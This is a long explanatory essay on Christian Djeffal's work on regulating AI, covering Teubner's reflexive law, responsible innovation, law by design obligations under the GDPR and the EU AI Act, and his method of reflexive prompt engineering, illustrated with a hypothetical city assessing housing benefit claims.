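# Christian Djeffal on reflexive law for artificial intelligence

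## What does "reflexive" mean in law and in innovation policy?

Christian Djeffal has been Professor of Law, Innovation and Legal Design at the Technical University of Munich since July 2019. He argues that law should shape artificial intelligence while people are designing and using it. He thinks lawmakers should set fixed limits on what a system may do, and also require its designers and users to assess effects, weigh values against each other and choose measures. His university profile page, *Prof. Dr. Christian Djeffal*, lists a 2025 paper on "reflexive prompt engineering" among his key publications. "Reflexive law for AI" is best read as a description of a position found across his work, not as the name of a finished theory.

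The word "reflexive" has separate histories in law and in innovation policy. Sociologists of law began using it in the 1980s to describe law that regulates how organisations reach results without prescribing the results. Scholars of innovation policy use it to describe people who examine their own assumptions while they develop a technology.

The legal history centers on the difference between outcome rules and procedural duties. An outcome rule fixes the result, for example by forbidding a product or capping a pollutant at a set level. A procedural duty obliges someone to carry out steps, such as assessing a risk, documenting a choice or consulting the people affected, and leaves the result to them. *Refining Reflexive Environmental Law by Nature and Nurture* (Ross and de Almeida, 2024) shows that European environmental law contains plenty of both. A performance standard in a pollution permit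 is an outcome rule. The EU's directive on environmental impact assessment imposes a procedural duty. A developer must describe the project and its likely significant effects on the environment, but decides which improvements to make.

### Teubner's three kinds of law

The legal usage comes from Gunther Teubner, a German sociologist of law and scholar of private law. His *Substantive and Reflexive Elements in Modern Law* (1983) started from a general disappointment with the regulatory state. Politicians were debating deregulation, and legal scholars were complaining that statutes had spread into families, neighbourhoods and schools. Two Americans, Philippe Nonet and Philip Selznick, had proposed that law was moving toward a "responsive" stage that was more purposeful and more participatory. Teubner divided this stage into law that pursues set purposes and law that organises how others decide.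 He argued that the two work on different principles and that only the second has good prospects.

A disputed contract shows the difference between formal, substantive and reflexive law. Under formal law, a court asks only whether certain general conditions hold, such as a "meeting of the minds". The state guarantees a framework and is indifferent to what private parties do inside it. Under substantive law, legislatures and courts set or alter the terms themselves to reach a particular outcome, and the state takes responsibility for correcting the market. Under reflexive law, the state structures the bargaining. It tries to give the parties roughly equal power and adds mechanisms that make them take account of effects on outsiders, then lets them agree on anything they like. Teubner's phrase for this is "regulated autonomy", and he expected lawmakers to redistribute property rights to achieve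 it, so it is not deregulation.

Teubner's best example is collective bargaining. In his account, labour law mainly shapes how unions and employers organise, sets a procedure for their negotiations, and widens or narrows what each has the competence to decide, rather than dictating what they agree. Lawmakers can thus balance bargaining power, but they influence wages only indirectly. These are the kinds of rules Teubner means by norms of organisation, procedure and competence.

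Teubner's closest example to AI regulation is company law. He wanted rules that would make corporations build effective internal controls, sensitive to the harm they cause outside the company, to replace control by outside intervention. He was less sure of consumer protection, which he called "a shaky example". He wrote that the strategy "necessarily fails" where inequalities of power and information are strong enough to resist attempts to equalise them. This limit matters when applying the theory to AI, because the people an AI system scores or sorts usually know far less about the system than the company running it.

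### Why lawmakers cannot steer directly

Teubner draws on the systems theory of the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann to argue against simply legislating for a desired outcome. According to Luhmann, modern society has divided into specialised systems such as the economy, politics, science, education and law, each with its own task and logic. As they specialise, these systems become too complex for anyone working in one to understand another adequately. To plan an economy in detail, a legislature would need a model of it that neither politicians nor judges possess.

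A year later Teubner (1984), in *Autopoiesis in Law and Society*, added a stronger premise. "Autopoiesis", a term from biology, means that a system produces its own elements out of its own elements. In law, a decision is valid because it rests on a rule, and a rule is valid because courts apply it. The elements of the legal system are communications, so individual people are outside it. If every system works only with its own elements, no system can intervene directly in another. Each can only build an internal model of the outside world and react to that model.

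A statute aimed at schools therefore addresses schools as lawyers picture them, and the schools respond to it in their own terms. On this view, lawmakers are wrong to assume that a goal leads to a programme, which then causes the desired behaviour. They can only stimulate the other system, from outside, to regulate itself.

Lawmakers who try to steer directly anyway will fail in one of three ways. The 1983 article describes these failures but doesn't give them a collective name. Krimpedia's *Trilema regulatório*, a Portuguese-language wiki entry, traces the "regulatory trilemma" to Teubner's *After legal instrumentalism?* (1984).

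- *Ineffectiveness.* People in the regulated field carry on by their own logic, and the rule changes nothing.
- *Colonisation of society.* The rule works, but at the price of established patterns of social life. Teubner's cases are education and welfare, where legal programmes suited the life they regulated badly.
- *Materialisation of law.* Here the damage falls on law itself. Judges who have to settle questions of economics, teaching and politics stop reasoning as lawyers, and nothing comparable takes the place of legal reasoning.

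Norms of organisation, procedure and competence are meant to avoid these problems, mostly because they require less knowledge from the legislature. A legislature that obliges a company to examine its own effects needs to know something about how companies take decisions, but not which decision is right. The company works out the substance in its own terms, so the rule should influence the company without overriding how it works. A judge who reviews the matter asks whether the company took the required steps, which is a question lawyers know how to answer.

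Luhmann himself objected in *Einige Probleme mit „reflexivem Recht“* (1985) that law is also a closed system, and that nobody had yet explained how one such system could regulate others that can only regulate themselves. This is a problem for procedural duties too. A duty to consult is as much a legal communication as a price cap is, and a company can interpret it in its own terms, as a form to fill in. If closure makes outcome rules futile, it therefore threatens procedural duties for the same reason, and a weaker version of the premise that leaves room for procedural duties must also leave some room for outcome rules.

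In an early application of the theory, the legal scholar Eric Orts interpreted the EU's Eco-Management and Audit Scheme as reflexive law. Under the scheme, companies collect and publish information about their environmental performance, and a third party audits it. No one tells them which emissions to cut. The hope is that reporting and auditing will lead managers to make improvements that regulators would not have known to demand.

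Ross and de Almeida argue that reflexive instruments have proved just as open to ossification and to capture by the market as traditional regulation. They also cite a warning from Michael Power, a scholar of auditing, that disclosure regimes always risk becoming ineffective, colonising or captured. These are nearly the same three failures as in the trilemma that reflexive law was meant to remedy. They also report that exceptionally strict standards for the disposal of hazardous waste drove companies to innovate further upstream, so that the rules no longer applied to them. Those standards regulated outcomes rather than procedures, yet they made firms rethink what they were doing, so whether a rule is procedural does not settle whether it prompts reflection.

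### Blankenburg's attack and Teubner's reply

Within a year, the empirical sociologist Erhard Blankenburg attacked the theory in *The Poverty of Evolutionism* (1984). He objected first to the idea that law was evolving toward reflexive forms. He saw cycles instead, in which jurists formalise the law and then return to more substantive standards. He also argued that reflexive law was not new. The Prussian General Law, which Frederick the Great ordered in 1780, had left much regulation to guilds and landed gentry, and so already met Teubner's criteria.

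Blankenburg's more damaging argument was that, in practice, procedural rules add to existing regulation rather than replace it. Legislators use them when they enter a field that has so far run itself and do not yet know what to prescribe, a technique he called "a step in the door for legalization and judicialization". People then contest decisions in court, judges build up precedents, supervisory bodies fill the gaps with detailed rules, and the field ends up with more law than before.

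He also disputed Teubner's examples. Workers had forced employers to negotiate through strikes, slow-downs and boycotts, often illegally, and labour law was then introduced to contain a conflict already under way. When the British government tried to impose procedures on industrial relations in the early 1970s, the unions boycotted them and the government had to withdraw the act. Consumer bodies such as Germany's product tester Stiftung Warentest get their influence from publicity, not from legal powers. In companies, an advisory board may make the organisation more responsive or merely absorb protest, depending on how its members are selected and what powers they have. In German schools, critics had found that such bodies deflected protest.

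Teubner replied in the same volume of the journal and conceded more than his tone suggests. He denied ever having meant evolution as a necessary climb to higher stages. He called it trivial that procedural law has existed for centuries, and said he was interested in which procedures could cope with highly autonomous social systems. He expected legalisation to continue and claimed only that its quality might change. But he did not defend the examples of collective bargaining, consumer bodies and company boards. He moved to the more abstract level of autopoiesis and left Blankenburg's account of them unanswered.

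After this exchange, the evolutionary story is no longer tenable, and Teubner had in any case described it as "merely hypothetical". The theory can also no longer be read as a promise of less law. The distinction between formal, substantive and reflexive law still holds because it is used to classify rules, not to make predictions. The argument from knowledge holds too, because it doesn't depend on closed systems, only on people inside a field knowing things a legislature does not.

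Blankenburg even supplies some of its best support. He thinks sensible lawmakers have long started with procedure when regulating a new field and left the substance for later. AI is such a field. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) propose a way for regulators and companies to learn from applying the EU's AI Act. Their paper, *MARLA*, observes that there is no consensus on what threshold counts as compliance for bias, robustness, accuracy and explainability in a given context. A legislature can hardly write such thresholds into law without agreement on them. It can impose procedural duties instead, but whether these change anyone's conduct is an empirical question, and neither man had much evidence on it.

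Teubner has since moved beyond reflexive law, which *Gunther Teubner's Critical Systems Theory* (2025) treats as only one of three phases in his work. In *Expanding Europe's conflicts-law constitution* (2025), Teubner worries less about the clumsiness of law than about the economy and politics overrunning science, art, education and medicine. He wants constitutional safeguards against that expansion and applies the idea to Europe's digital law.

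### Responsible innovation

In innovation policy, "reflexive" belongs to a different literature, on responsible innovation, an approach that builds foresight, self-examination, public involvement and readiness to change course into research and development. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013), in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, worked out the approach's standard form, partly alongside a major research project on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate.

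Their framework has four dimensions. Anticipation means systematically asking "what if" about plausible effects as well as intended ones. Reflexivity means that researchers and their institutions scrutinise their own activities, commitments and assumptions, recognise the limits of what they know, and accept that others may see the problem differently. Inclusion brings members of the public and others with a stake into the discussion. Responsiveness is the capacity to change direction based on what the other three reveal.

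The vocabulary was never quite fixed. In a companion chapter, *A Framework for Responsible Innovation*, Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues call the dimensions anticipatory, reflective, deliberative and responsive. "Reflective" is arguably the better word, because readers would not confuse it with Teubner's "reflexive".

The two meanings lead to different measures. If a company builds software to rank job applicants, a lawmaker following Teubner might give the works council a right to see the test results and delay the launch, and might require the company to appoint someone responsible for the system. This can work even though the managers may think it a nuisance, because objections now come up inside the company and someone there has to deal with them. Responsible innovation depends on the developers questioning their own assumptions. They would have to ask whether "resembles the people we promoted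 before" is a fair definition of a good applicant, and perhaps whether anyone should rank applicants by machine at all.

For Teubner, democratic structures inside institutions serve mainly "the internal reflexion of social identity", by which he meant that a system takes account of its own role among other systems and limits itself accordingly. He explicitly did not mean personal soul-searching or participation for its own sake. Stilgoe and colleagues, by contrast, make inclusion a dimension in its own right.

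Each approach can help with the other's weakness. A company can follow a procedure perfectly without anyone reflecting on the technology, and an engineer who does reflect on it may have no power to stop anything. Later writers on AI regulation tend to combine the two approaches, with some reason. Buscemi and colleagues describe implementing the AI Act as responsible innovation, but they add that institutions have to organise the four dimensions and cannot presume them. They therefore use the vocabulary of Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten for a purpose close to Teubner's.

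Djeffal's own use of "reflexive" seems to lean toward responsible innovation, as in the title of his 2025 paper, *Reflexive prompt engineering: A framework for responsible prompt engineering and AI interaction design*. His legal work looks more like Teubner's, especially his interest in law by design obligations, which are duties to pursue legal goals throughout the creation and life of a technology, with discretion over the means. The resemblance doesn't show that his work derives from Teubner's, though, and a lawyer can defend such duties without accepting any of Luhmann's sociology.

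## What does Djeffal want the law to require of those who build and use AI?

Djeffal argues for regulating AI while people are still designing it because he thinks very little about its effects is settled in advance. In *AI, Democracy and the Law* (2019), he describes five respects in which AI is open. It began as a research question about whether machines can solve complex problems independently, and researchers still disagree about whether such a machine must be intelligent or only act as if it were. The term covers many technologies, from decision trees to neural networks. The resources required also vary, since some systems need huge sets of labelled data and others need hardly any. Developers may aim to replace people or to extend their abilities. The uses range from autonomous weapons to care robots.

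A system's effects on people therefore depend on human choices. Software that assigns children to schools can be designed to favor the shortest route, the safest route or a good social mix of pupils. Djeffal thinks computer scientists, who are trained to pursue goals such as efficiency, often overlook the alternatives. Some choices also involve trade-offs. To find out whether a system discriminates, developers may need data on ethnic origin, which data protection law strictly protects. A more accurate model may be too complex for anyone to understand.

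Other choices come after the software is finished. Djeffal's example is the use of credit scores, which predict whether someone will repay a loan, to judge whether an employee is reliable. The score's design does not require that use, so his argument implies duties for the users of AI as well as its developers.

A technology's possible uses are not all equally likely, and Djeffal partly accepts this. In the earlier German chapter *Normative Leitlinien für künstliche Intelligenz in Regierung und öffentlicher Verwaltung*, Djeffal notes that widely shared software libraries and training data can steer later development. This is a reason to regulate early, since a choice gets harder to reverse once others have built on it.

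### What law can do to technology

Djeffal thinks law can limit technology, motivate its development and guide its design. The limiting role is the familiar one. For example, data protection law may forbid a developer to train a model on personal data without a legal basis.

Law motivates technology when it encourages or even compels its use. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities obliges states to promote research into technologies that help disabled people. In the German chapter, Djeffal suggests that the EU's right to good administration could even oblige an authority to introduce AI if the authority would otherwise be badly inefficient.

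In its design function, law sets goals for developers and sets out how to balance them. Djeffal's main example is Article 25 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. The article requires organisations to build data protection into their systems.

Public authorities also need a basis in legislation for any use of AI that affects human rights. Djeffal's test is the effect on rights, so even a system that only makes recommendations may need such a basis. He wants courts to set conditions on these uses rather than simply allow or forbid them. In its Lisbon judgment, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court allowed a transfer of powers to the EU on condition that the German parliament could influence their use. The constitutional court of Baden-Württemberg let a university president take over powers from the professors, but only if the president became accountable to them. Djeffal would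 similarly ask a public body that delegates decisions to AI what it will add to restore democratic control. Professors can vote a president out, but nobody can hold software to account in that way, so any such condition has to bind the people who run the system.

He also proposes his own design principle, "designability". Developers should make a system changeable, and make the system, the choices behind it and the ways of altering it intelligible to everyone it affects. He admits that developers will rarely achieve this fully. But he is too quick to call machine learning "changeable by definition". The principle is meant to protect the influence of the people a system affects, and someone refused a loan by a model can't retrain it as an engineer can.

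### Article 22 of the GDPR as a design duty

Djeffal has applied this thinking to an existing rule, Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by legislation and explicit consent. Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, reads the article as a law by design obligation. On his reading, an organisation must design the whole system, including the human procedures around the software, to respect people's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. It therefore has to assess the system's good and bad effects and take measures against the bad ones.

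The rule was originally much stricter. In the 1970s a scandal broke out in France over SAFARI, a government plan to link its records on every citizen through a single identifier. The French data protection act of 1978 then banned fully automated decisions by public bodies and private companies, and barred courts from using software even to support a decision. Legislators feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". The European Commission first proposed a similar general ban for the EU's data protection directive of 1995, and the European Parliament added exceptions.

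These exceptions make Djeffal's reading possible, because a duty to design automated decisions to be acceptable only makes sense if some of them are lawful. For contracts and consent, Article 22 requires the organisation to take "suitable measures", including at least a way to obtain human intervention and contest the decision. That wording could be read to include a design duty. His reading fits less well where legislation authorises the decision, as is usual for public authorities, because the GDPR then requires the legislature to lay down the measures.

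In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle. It also held that calculating a score can itself count as an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on the score. On Djeffal's reading, this would bring more systems under the design duty, though the court did not have to decide whether Article 22 requires a full assessment of effects.

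### Law by design obligations

Djeffal describes the wider class of such duties in *Law by design obligations: The future of regulating digital technologies in Europe?*, published in *Computer Law & Security Review* in November 2025 (volume 59, article 106232). His university, TUM, lists it as peer-reviewed. Djeffal (2024) used the same title for an abstract.

Under his definition, a law by design obligation applies throughout a technology's life, sets legal goals and leaves discretion over how to meet them. Article 25 of the GDPR does all three. It applies both when an organisation chooses its means of processing data and during the processing itself. Its goal is to put data protection principles into effect. It mentions pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes, but only as an example of a suitable measure. A law by design obligation thus differs from software that enforces a legal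 rule automatically, because people still have to decide what the law's goals mean for their system.

Djeffal traces the practice to the data protection law of the 1970s. At first such duties concerned only data protection and security, but he now counts 45 design goals in European legislation. *"By design" principles considered harmful* also observes that these principles have multiplied since the GDPR, citing a 2024 EU cybersecurity law that requires secure default settings. The count is evidence that legislators like the technique, but it doesn't show how much weight each goal carries or whether engineers act on it. With 45 goals, developers will often find that two conflict.

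Lawmakers who write such a duty must make choices that Djeffal sorts into five groups. The GDPR examples in the table illustrate them but do not come from Djeffal.

| Group | What lawmakers decide | Example from the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whom the duty binds, and above what threshold | Article 25 binds the organisation that decides why and how to process data, not the maker of its software |
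| Goals | How detailed the goals are, and what happens when they conflict | The principles of data protection, such as collecting no more data than necessary |
| Procedure | Which assessments and measures to require, how often, and how to keep them proportionate | Organisations weigh the risks against cost and the state of the art |
| Shared knowledge | How people learn within and across organisations | Certification schemes and codes of conduct |
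| Accountability | What to document, who is responsible, and how to enforce the duty | Records, data protection officers and fines |

Legal duties are by definition enforceable, which separates Djeffal's proposal from a code of ethics. Moraes (2026), in *From Ethics to effective Legal Protection*, makes the same point about "ethics by design", which tries to build ethical principles into AI development but gives nobody the means to enforce them.

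Djeffal also names four features that set these duties apart from traditional regulation. The duties translate legal principles into goals for a particular technology and its setting. They extend the law's influence over time, starting before any harm occurs and lasting as long as the technology does. They make lawyers and engineers from different sectors work together. And they turn each organisation's separate efforts to comply into collective learning. This last feature is more of an aspiration, because shared knowledge is also one of the five matters on which he says lawmakers have a choice, and a duty without it would still meet his three-part definition.

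The claim about time also depends on how the duties are put into practice. Technical standards will spell out the EU AI Act for engineers, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) finds that these standards follow the traditional product-safety method, which assumes that a system's relevant properties are known when it goes on the market. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with some independence, may not have such fixed properties. If engineers simply follow the standards, a duty that should last for the life of the system could become just a check before launch.

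### Is this reflexive law?

In *AI, Democracy and the Law*, Djeffal makes his case without the phrase "reflexive law" or Teubner's theory of it. He draws instead on actor-network theory, a social theory that studies people and technical objects as parts of one network. He uses it to argue that talk of "algocracy", or rule by algorithm, hides the people who decide how algorithms are used.

He does use related words elsewhere. TUM's profile of him describes a "reflexive development of constitutional law" in light of what new technology makes possible, meaning that constitutional lawyers should rethink their own subject. The profile also lists RechTech, a project on legal reflection when people advise on technological development. Neither of these phrases refers to a type of regulation, and the title of his paper on prompting doesn't either, so "reflexive law" is mostly a label readers give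 his work.

The label "reflexive" also fits only partly, because Teubner's reflexive law leaves the result to the parties, whereas a law by design obligation begins with a goal that the legislature or the constitution has already set. In Teubner's terms, the obligation is reflexive only in its means, since its ends are substantive. A company that examined its product thoroughly and concluded that privacy did not matter might satisfy a purely procedural duty, but it would breach Article 25 of the GDPR.

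### A city assesses benefit claims

Suppose a city buys AI software to assess claims for housing benefit. Under the EU AI Act, the company that developed the software is the provider and the city is the deployer. Both have detailed duties because the Act classes systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk. Djeffal, Mehl and Müller (2024), in *The EU AI Act's Impacts on Digital Health*, call the Act's method "by-design" because it states general aims, such as human oversight, and leaves people in each sector to turn them into specific requirements. Under the 2024 text of the Act, these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for a system of this kind.

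*Risk management (Article 9).* The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, and take measures against them. It must repeat this throughout the system's life, using what it learns after launch. If it discovers that the software misjudges seasonal workers because their income varies from month to month, it must remove the risk through better design as far as is technically feasible, control what remains, and give the city the information it needs. It must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as caseworkers approving every recommendation without reading the file. The provider chooses its metrics and thresholds before testing, and any remaining risk must be one it judges acceptable.

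*Human oversight (Article 14).* The provider must build the system so that caseworkers can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. The European Commission warned of this tendency in 1992, when it wrote that computer output has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character". The city must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to disagree with the software. If they nearly always follow its score anyway, the SCHUFA ruling suggests that Article 22 of the GDPR may also apply.

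*Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27).* Before first use, the city must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how staff will oversee it, and what the city will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. It then notifies the market surveillance authority, the public body that supervises such products. The authority does not have to approve the assessment before the city uses the system, and Article 27 sets no level of risk at which the city must abandon its plan. The city also doesn't have to consult claimants. Djeffal and colleagues report a similar criticism of the development phase, where involving stakeholders is voluntary.

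A real case in Djeffal's German chapter shows what such an assessment should catch. Australia's "Online Compliance Intervention" compared official records and sent people a letter and a text message when the figures did not match. Anyone who failed to object got a demand for payment. At times the system started fifty times as many cases as before, and many of its results were obviously wrong. The authority could not answer all the enquiries, so it hired temporary staff and outsourced calls to a private company. Poor and vulnerable people suffered most, because they were least able to contest the demands. The alleged debts were overpaid welfare benefits, though Djeffal describes the scheme as a way to collect tax debts. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

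Lawmakers could instead have set a maximum error rate, say 2 per cent of claims. Such an outcome rule is much easier to enforce, because a court can compare the error rate with the limit, and the city can't avoid the limit by producing a well-written assessment. In the Australian case, a cap might have stopped the system early, whereas officials keen to recover money could have written an assessment that approved it.

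But a cap can miss errors that fall mainly on one group. Suppose the city handles 10,000 claims, 9,000 from people with steady incomes and 1,000 from seasonal workers. If the software gets 1 per cent of the steady earners' claims wrong and 11 per cent of the seasonal workers', it makes 90 errors in the first group and 110 in the second. The total is 200, exactly 2 per cent of all claims, so the system passes. A provider that follows Article 9 properly should find this pattern and deal with it. Lawmakers could set a separate cap for seasonal workers, but only if they knew in advance that this group was at risk. They would also need an agreed way to count errors, and in Australia even the number of false demands was in dispute.

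The two techniques are compatible, and the AI Act uses both. Its bans have applied since 2 February 2025. One forbids scoring people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if this leads to worse treatment in an unrelated context. If the city's software lowered claimants' scores for quarrelling with their neighbours, it would probably fall under that ban, and no impact assessment could make it lawful. Djeffal's emphasis on design leaves room for such limits. The headline of a 2023 interview with him was about why AI needs red lines and which rules would go too far.

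## How are developers, lawyers and users supposed to reflect?

A company that has to assess its system must still decide who does the assessing, when, and how. Djeffal has worked on this in separate projects for lawyers who advise developers, for social media users, and for people who write instructions for chatbots. The four dimensions of responsible innovation (anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness) are a fair test of his methods, since he and his co-authors recommend responsible innovation as a model for applying the AI Act.

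### Lawyers in the design process

If a company consults its lawyers only when a product is nearly finished, the lawyers can do little except approve it or object. The RechTech project (2021–2024) started from the idea that lawyers could contribute earlier and more creatively. Its English description, TUM's *Reflexive Law and Reflections of Legal Technological Consultation*, proposes to explore law as a "resource for technological design". For instance, the legal principle of collecting no more data than necessary might lead an engineer to process voice commands on the phone rather than on a server.

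The project's English title sounds like Teubner, but its German title, *Reflexive rechtliche Beratung bei Innovationen und Technologieentwicklungen*, translates as "Reflexive legal advice in innovation and technology development". The project's 14-page final report (2024) has the same German title.

Djeffal worked with the sociologist Sabine Maasen of the University of Hamburg on a project funded by the German research ministry. The project had two "interventions", meaning methods of giving legal advice to technology projects. One is about designing technology to comply with the law, and the other is about innovation processes that serve ethical, legal and social goals.

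The city that assesses housing benefit claims shows how the two methods might differ. Under the first, a lawyer and the developers would work out what caseworkers need to see on the screen to overrule the software. Under the second, the team might begin with people who are entitled to the benefit but never claim it, and ask what would reach them. The answer could be a simpler form and no AI. The second method is therefore better at prompting reflexivity, because the team has to consider what the technology is for, which a team can avoid under the first.

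The researchers planned to develop, test and improve both methods in rounds, which is a form of responsiveness. Inclusion is weaker, because Universität Hamburg's *RechTech* describes a continuing dialogue with professionals and the general public, which is different from giving benefit claimants a place in the city's design meetings. Neither university's description gives the number of development teams that took part or the changes they made as a result, so the descriptions are evidence of what the project intended, not of whether the advice worked.

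The article on digital health by Djeffal and colleagues, also funded by the ministry's grant, shows why developers might want such advice. It reviews the literature on the AI Act and finds four complaints: the Act overlaps awkwardly with other laws, its wording is vague, it costs too much to comply with, and it protects affected people too little. For example, the GDPR makes whoever controls the data, in practice usually the deployer, responsible for impact assessments, while the AI Act mostly addresses the developer.

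The review gives the Act's standard for training data as an example of unrealistic wording, citing critics who called it "utopian" and "practically impossible" to meet. They were writing in 2021 and 2022 about a draft that required data to be "free of errors and complete". The final text requires this only "to the best extent possible", so their complaint is now much weaker. A lawyer on the design team could help with overlaps and vague wording, for example by combining the paperwork that different laws require. The lack of protection for affected people is harder for a lawyer to fix when they are paid by the developer.

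Even a willing team has to turn a legal rule into something an engineer can build and check. Djeffal worked on this in Coding Public Value (2020 to 2023), a project with software engineers and media scholars. According to TUM, they wanted to translate the legal, political and user requirements of public-service media into requirements and quality checks for software. Suppose a broadcaster has a legal duty to present a range of opinions. Its engineers can try to stop the recommendation system from filling a viewer's page with one point of view, but they first have to decide how to classify viewpoints and over what period to measure the balance, because the statute doesn't specify either.

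Researchers have not settled how to do this. The *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (2026) still lists as open questions how to translate laws into software design and how to evaluate whether a design satisfies a law. Another open question is how to trace a design through to the finished software, so that someone notices when well-intentioned developers change it to work around a practical constraint. This matters for RechTech because a lawyer who helps with the design and then leaves would miss those changes.

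Djeffal's group has also tried to train people for this work. In 2020 and 2021 it offered a course in which engineering and social science students worked together to analyse AI applications in healthcare and law. The engineers were to learn about legal requirements and ethical implications, and the social scientists about how AI works and what people mean by a biased system. The course description mentions responsible research and innovation, which is a clearer sign of where Djeffal's idea of reflection comes from than the RechTech title.

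### Users who assess a platform

REMODE ("Re-Booting Content Moderation"), which Djeffal and the researcher Daan Herpers ran from July 2022 to June 2023, brings outsiders into the process. The EU's Digital Services Act obliges very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. TUM's *REMODE* says that platforms should involve users and other affected people in this work. But the Act puts that expectation in a recital, a part of the preamble that helps courts interpret the law but creates no duty of its own, and applies it only "where appropriate".

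The project set out to combine participatory technology assessment, in which members of the public deliberate about a technology, with participatory design, in which future users help to shape it. Its description mentions the risk of personalised content nudging young people into self-destructive behaviour. A platform worried about dieting videos, for example, could ask a panel of teenagers and parents to hear from doctors and engineers and then judge how serious the problem is. The same teenagers could then try out changes to the feed, such as a button that clears everything the system has inferred about them.

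This method helps inclusion more than Djeffal's others do. It should also help with anticipation, because teenagers know things about how a feed affects them that its engineers don't. Responsiveness is harder, because a platform that earns money from the time people spend watching might readily add the button but ignore the panel's view that it should stop recommending the videos. Blankenburg's point about advisory boards also applies here. A method can improve how a platform selects the panel, but only a law or the company can give the panel power.

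REMODE promised a toolbox, a collection of best practices and an overview of possible design solutions. These would make participation easier to organise, but a platform would still need evidence that participation leads to better risk assessments. Demand for such a method extends beyond social media. Mantelero (2025), a legal scholar, wants a model for the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessments that combines expert evaluation with participation by the people whose rights are at stake. He also wants the assessment to be "lean", and these aims conflict because recruiting and briefing a panel takes time and money.

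### Five steps for writing a prompt

Djeffal's most detailed method is for people who use AI systems that someone else has built. A prompt is the text a user sends to a language model. Some applications add an internal "system prompt" that shapes every answer, according to *Prompt engineering*, an explainer from the Bavarian research institute bidt. In *Reflexive Prompt Engineering*, Djeffal (2025) divides responsible prompting into five components: prompt design, system selection, system configuration, performance evaluation and prompt management. He presented the paper at a leading computer science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

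The following example is not Djeffal's. A caseworker in a German city has refused a claim for housing benefit and wants a chatbot to draft the letter:

> Explain in plain language why the city has refused housing benefit. Use only the reasons in the attached decision. State how and by when the applicant can object.

*Prompt design* raises the question of what the city owes the applicant. German authorities have to give reasons for such a decision and explain how to challenge it, and the second and third sentences of the prompt reflect those duties. If the caseworker had asked for "a friendly letter that helps the applicant accept the decision", the chatbot might have written a kinder letter that discouraged people from objecting when they had good grounds. Germani and Spitale (2026) argue in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* that prompting is a normative act for this sort of reason, and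 their principles include avoiding deceptive framing.

*System selection* comes next, though it would make sense for the city to settle it first. The decision contains details of the applicant's income and perhaps of a disability. If the chatbot runs on another company's servers, the city needs a data protection agreement with that company and has to know where the data goes. It should also ask whether it needs a language model for this, since a standard letter with a few fixed paragraphs would avoid the risk of an invented reason for refusal.

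Under *system configuration*, the city chooses settings such as the "temperature", which controls how random the model's choice of words is. At a high temperature, two applicants with identical cases may get noticeably different explanations, which is a problem for an authority that must treat people equally. The city also has to decide whether the chatbot can read the whole case file or only the decision, and data protection law favours limiting it to the decision.

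For *performance evaluation*, staff could run the prompt on 200 old decisions and count the letters that contain an invented reason or a wrong deadline. A wrong deadline has legal consequences, because people in Germany normally have one month to object, but a year if the authority's instructions were missing or incorrect. Staff should also compare results for different groups, such as seasonal workers, whose decisions are likely to be more complicated. They could ask former claimants whether the letters are easy to understand. A person has to decide how many errors are too many.

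*Prompt management* then covers who may change the prompt, where the city keeps old versions, and when staff have to test it again. If an applicant complains in October about a letter from March, the city should be able to say which prompt and which model produced it. *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026) argues that software engineers should trace, evaluate and maintain prompts as carefully as other parts of a program. It describes current practice as immature and leaves open how organisations should govern it.

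The framework is useful partly because it covers cases the AI Act barely touches. If a caseworker decides the claim and a chatbot only drafts the letter, the chatbot probably falls outside the Act's high-risk class, so the duties to manage risks and assess effects on fundamental rights would not apply. But apart from data protection and administrative law, little would oblige the city to follow the five steps. They would be closer to a code of ethics than to the enforceable duties Djeffal advocates elsewhere.

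Of the four dimensions, the framework does best on reflexivity, since the caseworker has to notice that "helps the applicant accept the decision" contains an assumption about whose interests the letter serves. It also allows quick changes, because anyone with permission can rewrite a prompt in minutes. But a better prompt doesn't alter what the model learned in training, and Germani and Spitale add that prompting cannot replace expertise or a critical reading of the output. Applicants take part only if the city invites them to help evaluate the letters, so one person could carry out all five steps alone.

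According to the abstract of *Reflexive Prompt Engineering* (2025), Djeffal uses empirical evidence and real-world practices to show how each component can improve results for society. Such evidence can support individual components, but it would not show that people who follow the whole framework do better than people who simply write careful prompts. The abstract mentions no experiment comparing the two.

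Researchers on a related project, *Responsible Prompting Recommendation*, partly tested their approach with users. They interviewed 10 IT professionals, built a tool that suggests improvements while someone is writing a prompt, and observed IT professionals using it in 20 sessions. In a comparable test of Djeffal's framework, researchers would give it to some caseworkers and not to others, then compare the errors in their letters. Ideally, they would also check whether applicants with good grounds were more likely to object, because the framework is supposed to protect applicants.

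### What legal design adds to compliance

"Legal design" usually means making law easier to use. In Stiftung Forum Recht's *Transkript LTAR Klick Dir Deine Rechte* (2025), a practitioner describes helping companies' legal departments, which colleagues find slow and hard to understand, improve their service. Salo-Lahti and Haapio are more ambitious. In *Possibility-Driven Design and Responsible Use of AI for Sustainability* (2024), they complain that legal scholars have concentrated on past and present problems and neglected future possibilities. Djeffal's projects share this wider ambition and apply design to the technology itself.

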